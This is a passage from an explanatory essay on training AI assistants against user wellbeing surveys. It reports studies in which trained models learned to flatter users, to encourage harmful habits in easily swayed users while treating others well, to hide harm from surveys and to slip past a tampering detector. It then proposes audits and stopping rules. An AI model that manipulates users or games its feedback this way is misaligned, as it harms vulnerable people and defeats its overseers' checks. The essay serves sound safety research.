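| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

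The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons. They repeated this process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the action-advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

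Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model's background notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

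The model could also single out gameable users without such an obvious clue. In one test, half the users were gameable, and the only other difference between the two groups was whether they liked red or blue. The model learned to treat the red group badly. In another test, the opening situations were identical, so the model could distinguish gameable users only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

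Such targeting could let an assistant that harms 7% of its users pass a 5% budget. It would need to identify harmed users who make up 2% of all users and persuade them to say they are fine. It could treat everyone else as before.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The second was to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead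 to nudge users away from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions included a warning about hidden errors.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. When the researchers had a therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

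The experiment has important limits. Language models played all the users, and some situations were deliberately unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The main model was small and dates from 2024. The same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but this doesn't show how a much larger model with newer safety training would behave. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't clearly make the behaviour worse, so the experiment doesn't confirm the worry about long periods.

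In the experiment, the feedback served as a reward and arrived with every conversation. A survey used as a cost would give a much weaker signal, and only while the cost's weight, λ, is above zero. No published experiment appears to have repeated the test under those conditions. The result is still good evidence that an assistant can learn through training to influence users in ways that work on only a few of them, which seemed the least plausible part of the argument.

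### Approval and harm in real use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". This is the potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which involved distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

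When users chose to give feedback, they gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. A developer who had used low approval as the cost signal would therefore have scored these conversations as less harmful than average.

A later survey might correct some of this. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a survey a week later could have recorded that regret. A later survey would probably not help with users whose theory of persecution Claude had confirmed, because those who still believe it have no reason to report that the assistant misled them.

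The finding doesn't show that disempowering replies cause approval. The ratings concern potential rather than confirmed harm, and people who click a feedback button may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't say why. One possible explanation is that different people had started giving feedback, so even Anthropic couldn't tell from these data whether the conversations themselves had changed.

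*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering replies higher in quality and put more trust in the model that gave them, even though such replies risked changing their perceptions and behaviour for the worse. The preference held across scenarios and kinds of people. A cost based on loss of trust reported in surveys would therefore tend to be lower for a sycophantic assistant.

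Developers may not notice the problem until they start training on the feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving a commercial chatbot, describes a model that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, its predictions agreed well with the main reward model. But users often clicked at the end of a chat, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so training on the predictions encouraged flattery. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies. A survey question that tracks loneliness well before training could likewise become a poor measure of it once the assistant has been trained on the answers.

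OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how this can get past a company's own checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the other results. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so users' approval was a poor check on it. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

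### When the assistant asks the questions

A developer could have the assistant ask the weekly question itself during a chat. More people might answer, but some may be reluctant to criticise the assistant when it is the one asking. In two small experiments published in 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate how well it had done. In the first, people answered on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly, and their ratings varied less. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which used computers that spoke.

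Replications have had mixed results. In 2009 Laura Hoffmann and colleagues found that people showed some politeness towards an animated character that talked with them. But when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original text experiment in 2023, people were no longer polite to a desktop computer. She suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new.

An AI assistant is more like the animated character than the desktop computer, since it holds a conversation and may remember the user. Many participants in the Kirk trial chose to say goodbye to the model, and some of them may also have hesitated to tell it that it had made them lonely. An assistant that harms 6% of its users would pass if one in five of those users were too polite to say so, because only 4.8% would report harm.

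People may be more polite in their answers to a warmer assistant, and training would then make the assistant warmer because warmth discourages complaints. If politeness didn't vary with the assistant's behavior, it would be an ordinary response bias. An assistant that runs the survey also has more ways to affect the result than a form has, because it can choose when to ask and respond to a hesitant answer with sympathy.

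In a 2026 study, Anthropic used Claude to interview about 81,000 of its users about what they want from AI. In an earlier report on 1,250 interviews with professionals, Anthropic acknowledged that knowing an AI was interviewing them about AI may have affected people's answers. Interviews like these can explain why a user feels dependent, which a yes/no question can't. They are less suitable for setting λ, because the assistant would be collecting users' judgments of itself.

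### Whether a cost is safer than a reward

Unlike a reward, a budget stops putting pressure on the answers once λ falls to zero, but that can take a long time. Suppose the budget is 5%, the step size is 2, and reported harm stays at 8% for ten weekly rounds. λ rises by 0.06 each week, from 0 to 0.6. The assistant then learns a trick that lowers reported harm to 4%. λ now falls by only 0.02 a week, so it takes 30 weeks to return to zero, and training favours the trick throughout. If the trick instead lowers reported harm to exactly 5%, λ stays at 0.6.

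Training also creates the most pressure to distort survey answers when reported harm has been over the limit for a long time. If the assistant is hurting many people, this is when the developer most needs accurate answers.

A budget has another weakness that a fixed penalty partly avoids. Suppose the most useful version of an assistant harms 8% of users, and each further point of harm it avoids costs more usefulness than the last, with the price rising in a straight line from zero. One developer sets a 5% budget. Another chooses a fixed penalty that would also keep harm at 5% if everyone answered accurately. Then both assistants learn, at no cost in usefulness, to hide some of the harm:

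| Training method | Actual harm if answers are accurate | If 3 points of harm are hidden | If half the harm is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Fixed penalty | 5% | 5% | 6.5% |

With the budget, hiding harm keeps reported harm within the limit, so the penalty weight λ falls to zero and the assistant returns to its most useful and most harmful version. With the fixed penalty, if the assistant hides a constant 3 points, it still gains as much by avoiding each further point of real harm, so actual harm stays at 5%. If it hides half the harm, that gain is halved, and actual harm rises partway toward that of the most harmful version.

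The fixed penalty has the opposite fault, because it keeps rewarding the assistant for influencing the answers even when reported harm is close to zero. A budget is therefore safer if the main danger is endless flattery and manipulation, but a fixed penalty can be safer if the main danger is the harm that flattery and manipulation conceal. Concealed harm seems the more serious danger for loneliness and dependence, which weakens the case for a budget unless the developer can check the answers against something the assistant can't influence.

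The cutoff also affects which users training pushes the assistant to influence most. When the reward is an average wellbeing score, raising a contented user's reported wellbeing counts as much as raising a miserable user's by the same amount. With a yes/no cost, only answers that cross the cutoff matter, so flattering contented users who would have answered "not harmed" anyway doesn't reduce the cost. The assistant reduces it most by influencing users who would otherwise report harm, especially those just past the cutoff, who need the least persuading.

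## Keeping the survey independent and testing it during training

A developer can easily block the crudest kinds of influence by keeping the survey away from the assistant. Blocking the rest requires changing what training rewards or checking the answers against evidence that training never uses.

### Separating the survey from the assistant

The first step is to deliver the survey outside the conversation, for instance by e-mail, so that the assistant has no part in asking the questions. The assistant could still influence the answers by being especially warm the evening before the e-mail goes out.

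Random timing makes that trick less effective. Suppose 8% of users report harm in an ordinary week, but only 5% do when surveyed the day after the assistant has been unusually warm. If every survey goes out on Sunday, an assistant that turns warm on Saturdays gets the whole reduction. If surveys go out on random days, the same habit affects only a seventh of the answers, and reported harm falls to about 7.6%, though an assistant that is warm every day still gets the full reduction. The developer should draw the dates outside the assistant's own systems, so that the assistant can't infer them from a conversation.

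The developer also has to keep survey data out of the assistant's context (the text the model receives along with the user's message, such as saved memories and profile notes). This data includes past answers, invitations, and any record of who is in the sample. Otherwise, training could produce an assistant that treats the 10,000 surveyed users well and the other 990,000 as before. But users may mention the survey themselves. In the Kirk trial, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, well above the other measures of attachment, and the warm versions raised it by another 2.5 points. The assistant may also learn from ordinary conversation which users are easy to influence, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

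Finally, a neutral outside research group can run the questionnaire, sending the questions under its own name, storing the answers and giving the developer only totals. Users then have less reason to be polite to the company, and a team that is behind schedule can't try out wordings until one of them passes. This doesn't help when a month of using the assistant has shaped what a user sincerely believes. That problem may also grow over time, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI systems could gain more influence over people who grow more attached to them.

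### Asking about an action nobody took

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from almost the same problem. They imagine a personal assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are, and that learns to make the users easier to satisfy. Their solution is to collect feedback on an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out. The feedback is approval, a person's judgement of an action that takes its later consequences into account. Each round of training has four steps:

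1. In situation s, the agent draws an action a to carry out and, independently, an action k to ask about. Both come from its current policy.
2. It carries out a, which may distort how the person gives ratings.
3. The person rates k.
4. Training makes k more likely if the rating is high, and leaves a alone.

The update is

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α is a step size and d̃ is the rating, distortion included.

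Suppose people's true approval is 6 for an honest reply and 4 for a flattering one, but flattery puts them in such a good mood that they add 5 to whatever they rate next. The assistant currently sends each kind of reply half the time.

| Reply | True approval | Average rating when people rate the reply they got | Average rating when the two are decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |
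| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

Ordinary training favours flattery. With decoupling, the good mood raises the ratings of the flattering and honest replies by the same 2.5 points on average, so the honest reply still rates higher.

This works only if the distortion is the same whatever the person is rating. Uesato and colleagues admit that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. If flattery persuades people that flattery is good for them, the 5 points go only to ratings of flattery, which then average 6.5 against 6 for honesty. Honesty would be rated higher only if the assistant flattered less than 40% of the time.

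Decoupled approval was tested in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which it can push. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected hardly any apples. An agent trained on approval of its own actions, one step at a time, tampered in 18%. The decoupled version tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose training feedback didn't depend on the blocks, and did nearly as well at the task. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. The approval was a computed score, accurate by construction, and no human rater could match that accuracy.

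### Why wellbeing can't be decoupled in the same way

Users can say whether they approve of a draft that the assistant never sent, but an unsent reply can't make them lonelier. A user's loneliness at the end of March follows from the 400 replies they received, and contains no information about the 400 that the assistant might have sent instead. The developer could ask users to predict how another reply would have affected them, but those predictions would be another form of approval, and the developer surveys people about loneliness because approval misses it. Uesato and colleagues also expect people to find it harder to judge actions that nobody takes, because they have to imagine the consequences.

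Simulating the missing outcome doesn't look promising either. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained models on the score for each step alone, with no credit for later results. That score could include an overseer's forecast of how useful the step would be, so that the models would still plan ahead. In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that knowing the nationality raised the model's score. Under ordinary training, the model learned to leak the nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this, but the leaks returned when the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish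 the task.

A wellbeing survey is a measured result by design, so the same problem probably applies. A cost model trained on survey answers falls somewhere between a forecast and a result. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested something comparable in a small grid game where an agent can block a camera and score twice. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of episodes. With the best classifier trained on outcomes, it never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little.

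A developer could still adapt MONA by having trained raters forecast how each reply will affect the user's loneliness, training on those forecasts, and using the survey only to check them. No reply would then be rewarded for a survey answer given weeks later, which removes the incentive to influence users slowly. The method wouldn't stop flattery within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. They also don't recommend it for current systems, where they would increase monitoring first. The survey would also no longer be a training signal.

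### Giving no credit for changed answers

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers an alternative that keeps the measured score in training. The designer marks some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that rewards for them are hard to write and manipulating them can easily do harm. Training then ignores any gain that comes through those parts.

In the paper's example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still standing there, so pushing doesn't raise its score and it takes the long way round for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path.

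In a survey, the delicate parts are how users answer and whether they answer. The developer would want to know how many users would report harm if the new assistant had changed their loneliness but left their answering habits as they were under the old assistant. In the earlier comparison of three versions, the one that tells users how well they are doing won with a score of 0.640. Without its effect on answering habits, it scores 0.620, so the version that encourages users to see friends wins with 0.625.

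But the developer can't observe that figure, because nobody has both the new loneliness and the old habits. The paper explains that, beyond effects over a single time step, no experiment can identify it without further assumptions. In a survey, loneliness in the first week affects loneliness in the second, and that effect should count. Loneliness in the first week may also change the standards the user applies when answering in the second, and that effect shouldn't count. Randomising the assistant changes both the loneliness and the standards, so it can't separate the two effects by itself.

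The paper suggests three approximations. The designer can simulate how the delicate part would develop under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how it changes by itself, or hold it fixed at its starting value. A developer could base the first on data from users who still have the old assistant, and the last on calibration questions asked before launch. All three still require distinguishing loneliness from answering habits, which was the original problem. The developer also has to decide what counts as delicate, and can't use the causal diagram to separate a change in standards from a change in wellbeing.

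The paper treats decoupled approval as a special case of its method, in which the feedback mechanism is the delicate part. Nobody appears to have tested either method on people's reports of their own wellbeing. For now, path-specific objectives are more useful for stating what a correction should achieve than for making the correction.

### Why new respondents are not enough

A developer might train on one group's answers and test on another's, just as machine-learning teams usually check a model on data they kept out of training. This would show whether the cost model had merely fitted the quirks of the first group, or whether the assistant was treating that group better. It would not show whether the assistant was making everyone answer more kindly, because both groups talk to the same assistant and reported harm would fall equally in both.

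The developer needs a different survey from the one used in training, with other questions and another channel. *MONA* describes a similar case, in which a model wrote tests for its own code and, under ordinary training, learned to write easy ones. Its training score rose, but the code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept aside. Trying the model on new problems would have missed this if its own easy tests were still used to score the code.

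The second instrument also has to stay out of training. Uesato and colleagues built a tampering detector that caught every case in an agent that had not trained against it. When they used the detector as a penalty, the new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Using the second instrument to choose among versions leads to the same problem more slowly, because a team that retrains until a version passes is again selecting on noise.

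| Second instrument | Main advantage | Influence that remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural choices | Doesn't depend on how users describe themselves | The assistant can encourage the choice directly | The same choice can have several meanings |
| Reports by friends or relatives | Cover life away from the screen | Indirect, through the user | The loneliest users may have nobody to name |
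| Interviews by clinicians or trained staff | The interviewer can follow up vague answers | Changed standards | Expensive |
| Periods without the assistant | Recent warmth wears off | Lasting changes in standards | Stopping can cause distress |

Behavioural choices, such as the optional goodbye in the Kirk trial, are the easiest of these to collect but also the easiest to bias, because the assistant takes part in the conversation where the user makes the choice.

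Friends can notice problems that a user doesn't. Anderson and colleagues cite families who described weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and some relatives or friends who called the emergency services. Those were extreme cases, and a friend may not notice ordinary loneliness. Friends' reports also understate harm when harmed users are more likely to have nobody to name. If 9% of users are harmed, and half of them have no friend to name while all other users have one, only 4.7% of the users with a friend's report are harmed.

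The most direct test of dependence is for the developer to randomly assign some users to take a break from the assistant. If people on a two-week break become lonelier than people who keep using it, the assistant may have been helping them, or they may be going through withdrawal. A longer break could help distinguish the two, because withdrawal should fade. However, the most dependent users will be the least willing to take part.

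Interviews with a paid random sample look like the best regular check, since they can include people who have no friends or would refuse a break. Interviewers shouldn't know which version of the AI a person uses, and they should ask about some things that can be counted, such as days spent with other people.

### An audit over three rounds

Suppose the developer collects 10,000 answers to the regular survey in each round of training, and an outside group interviews 4,000 other users. The budget is 5%, the step size is 2 and λ starts at 0.60.

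| Round | Harmed, regular survey | Harmed, interviews | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3% | 9% | 0.54 |

The 4-point gap in round 1 is not alarming, because the interviews use different questions and a different cutoff. Its growth to 6 points is more worrying. The margin of error on that 2-point increase is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Meanwhile, λ is falling, so training is giving up less usefulness to prevent harm.

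The assistant may be influencing the reports in one of the ways already described, but the developer can't conclude that yet. The fall could also be due to survey fatigue, the season, or a real reduction in a mild kind of loneliness that the interviews don't pick up.

To separate these explanations, the developer needs a random group of users who have kept the round 1 assistant throughout and have answered just as many surveys. About 1,500 answers per version are enough to detect a difference between 5% and 3%. The developer compares the versions on the regular survey, then follows up a random sample of the people who didn't reply. The interviewers also put the regular survey's own question to users of both versions. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the difference between the old assistant and the new one:

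| Explanation | Regular survey | With nonrespondents followed up | Same question from an interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey fatigue or season | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Unhappy users stopped replying | 2 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Users answer the company more kindly | 2 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Standards changed, or mild loneliness fell | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

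Real results will be harder to interpret, since several of these can happen together. The last row also has two possible explanations, which call for opposite responses. Countable facts can help distinguish them. If users of the new assistant spend no more time with other people than users of the old one, and their friends have noticed no change, lowered standards are the more likely explanation.

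### A rule for stopping

The developer should write the stopping rule before training starts, when nobody yet has a promising model to defend. One workable rule tracks how much more the regular survey has improved than the interviews:

D = (fall in harm on the regular survey) − (fall in harm in the interviews)

Training stops if D is more than 2.33 times its standard error. If the two instruments are moving together, this gives a false alarm at about 1% of checks. In round 2, D is 1 point and its standard error is 0.7, so the threshold is about 1.6 points and training continues. In round 3, D is 2 points with the same standard error, so training stops. The rule also detects when the survey stays level while the interviews get worse. It misses any influence that distorts both instruments equally.

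After a halt, the developer should freeze λ and return users to the round 1 assistant, except those needed for the randomised test. Adding the interview results to the cost signal and continuing training would leave no independent evidence. If the test shows that the assistant influenced the reports, the developer has to change the survey or remove it from training, and replace the second instrument if it has leaked.

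### What users agree to

Users should know that they may be surveyed at random and how the developer uses their answers. The surveys are kept secret only from the assistant. But users who know that their answers train the assistant have a reason to answer strategically. A user who is attached to the assistant might deny any harm so that it stays warm, and an annoyed user might exaggerate the harm.

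Privacy and independence are mostly compatible, because both favour keeping individual answers with the neutral party. They conflict with credit assignment, which requires someone to match a person's answer about loneliness to that person's conversations. The neutral party could do the matching itself and return only group figures, such as the rate of harm among users who received many reassuring replies. It would have to withhold figures for small groups, since a figure for eight people can expose one of them. The resulting cost model would be cruder, but that seems acceptable for answers this sensitive.

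Someone who reports severe distress also needs a response. The neutral party should provide it, because survey data would enter the assistant's context if the assistant did. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, obtained informed consent and continuously monitored participants' welfare. A developer who deliberately leaves some users on a version that may be harming them needs the same safeguards, including the power to end the test early.

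### A training cost, a release test or monitoring

Everything so far assumes that the survey answers should be used to adjust training. The argument for this is that a cost signal shapes the assistant in every round and can push it away from harmful behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule against. But this use puts the most pressure on the answers, and it needs all three safeguards: the separation, the second instrument and the stopping rule.

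In a release test, the developer trains the candidate without the survey, then randomly gives some users the candidate and others the current assistant. After a month, it compares the harm the two groups report. The developer can apply the limit on harm relative to a reference policy here without a multiplier. With 10,000 answers per version and an allowance of 1 extra point of harm, the candidate passes if its estimate is less than about 0.5 points above the current assistant's. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector in the same way, to check whether to deploy a system. The developer still uses the answers for selection, but to choose among a few versions instead of to make thousands of small updates. But a month is a long delay for a company that ships often, and the test is worthless if managers can overrule it whenever the other results look good.

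Of the three, monitoring puts the least pressure on the survey answers, and only monitoring can follow people for a year or more. It suits broad measures such as general wellbeing, which change too slowly for a release test to detect. But users have already been harmed by the time the figures change, and nothing obliges the developer to act on them.

Starting with a release test for attachment or dependence, and monitoring afterwards, is easier to defend than training on the survey immediately. A developer could add one harm at a time to training once the regular survey and interview results have risen and fallen together over several releases. That agreement may not hold when the assistant is being trained to improve the answers, so the audit has to continue after training on them begins.
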